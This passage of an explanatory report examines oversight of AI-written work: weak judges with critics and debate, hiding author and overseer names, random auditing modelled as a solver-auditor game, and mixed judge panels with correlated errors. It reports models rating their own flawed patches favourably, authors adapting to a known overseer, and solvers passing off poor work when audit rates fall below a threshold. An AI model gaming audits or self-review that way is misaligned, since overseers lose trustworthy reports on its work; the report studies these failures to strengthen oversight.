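| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

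The size of the skill gap doesn't explain where the critic helped, since the larger Qwen pair had a narrower gap than the smaller pair but gained far more. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and did less checking of its own. With five pairs, this explanation is only a hypothesis, but it suggests a danger in giving a weak reviewer a famous assistant, since the reviewer may defer to the assistant instead of the author.

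Other studies of weak judges have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of scientific and technological questions. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judge did 6.3% better when two advisers worked through their disagreement than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse. A reviewing procedure that works for one judge may therefore fail for a stronger or weaker one.

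Most of this evidence comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### Hiding the author and the overseer

Hiding the author's name keeps a reviewer from checking the work less carefully because of that name, and hiding the overseer's name makes it harder for the author to adapt to that overseer. Both are easy to do. Telling the reviewer to ignore the name is a poor substitute, since *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites evidence that instructions to be fair are unreliable and often reduce bias only superficially.

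The main drawback of hiding names is that the reviewer loses information about the author's bug rate. This matters little when a test takes 3 minutes and a missed bug wastes 2 hours. The reviewer can always test, so knowing the name would save at most 3 minutes per program. If a test took an hour, testing would be worthwhile only when the chance of a bug was above 50%, and knowing which authors were reliable could save much more time.

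A reviewer should also start a new conversation, even if the author's name is masked. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate their own code patches and other actions. In a fresh conversation, the models rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the same conversation, just after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In one set-up, models were five times as likely to approve a patch containing a security flaw. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself.

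Explicit labels had more effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where judges scored the same selections of story elements about 0.4 points higher out of seven when the prompt called them the judge's own. Those selections had no right answer, unlike a code patch, which either works or doesn't. Labels may matter more when quality is harder to judge, which would make masking more useful for essays or research plans than for code.

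A platform should show reviewers what the work was supposed to do but hide who did it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold, and found that what a judge could see mattered more than which judge it was. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the requirements, the new answers were worse than the originals. A cheap judge that sees all the requirements may therefore be more useful than an expensive one that doesn't.

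### Checking at random

If a platform picks work for testing at random, a famous name can't reduce how often an author's work is tested. Random tests also show whether the author deserves its reputation. If 2.5% or more of its work had bugs, about 120 tests in a row would find none at most 5% of the time. At 3 minutes each, those tests take six hours, and the platform would have to start again whenever the owner changed the author's model.

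Random checks can also discourage an author from submitting poor work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a solver and an auditor. In an invented example, a solver gains 2 points by passing off poor work and loses 10 if the auditor catches it. Passing off poor work then loses the solver points on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 2/10, or 20%.

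Suppose the auditor is also rewarded, earning 5 points for catching poor work and losing 1 for each check. It gains by checking only if more than a fifth of the work is poor. In equilibrium, 20% of the work is poor and the auditor checks 20% of it. Doubling the solver's penalty to 20 points halves the rate of checking to 10% but leaves the share of poor work at 20%, so more poor work gets through. Agarwal and colleagues show that this equilibrium isn't stable, so models in training wouldn't necessarily settle there. They propose adjusting the rewards as the two models change.

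A platform could avoid the problem by fixing the rate of checks itself, at somewhat more than 20% in this example. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proves that random inspection can sometimes benefit the person delegating the work even when no one has committed to a fixed rate.

All of this depends on the overseer finding the fault when it checks. If it catches only half of poor work, the platform has to check more than 40% of all work. If it catches only a tenth, the expected penalty is 1 point even when everything is checked, which is less than the 2-point gain. A weak overseer can choose at random what to check, but a reliable test or a stronger reviewer has to check difficult work.

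### Mixed panels

A panel of models from different makers should reduce the influence of names, because the three code reviewers had different favourites. Popov also suggests averaging the scores of several models. But a panel does much less to correct errors its members share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. They answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as:

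independent votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

On the first set of questions, the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Unanimous verdicts on the first set were wrong 9% of the time.

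Newer studies also find that judges share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and choosing judges from different families didn't remove the overlap. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges and found that no way of combining their views significantly improved accuracy. Mixing models did help judges in the minority, who gave up wrong answers more often than right ones in mixed panels but did the opposite in panels of identical models.

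A mixed panel is therefore most useful when names are visible and nobody knows which reviewer is best. If a platform has measured its reviewers on similar work, it may do better to use the best one and spend the remaining budget on tests. Running the code can expose a bug that every model missed, unless the tests are based on the same mistaken assumptions.
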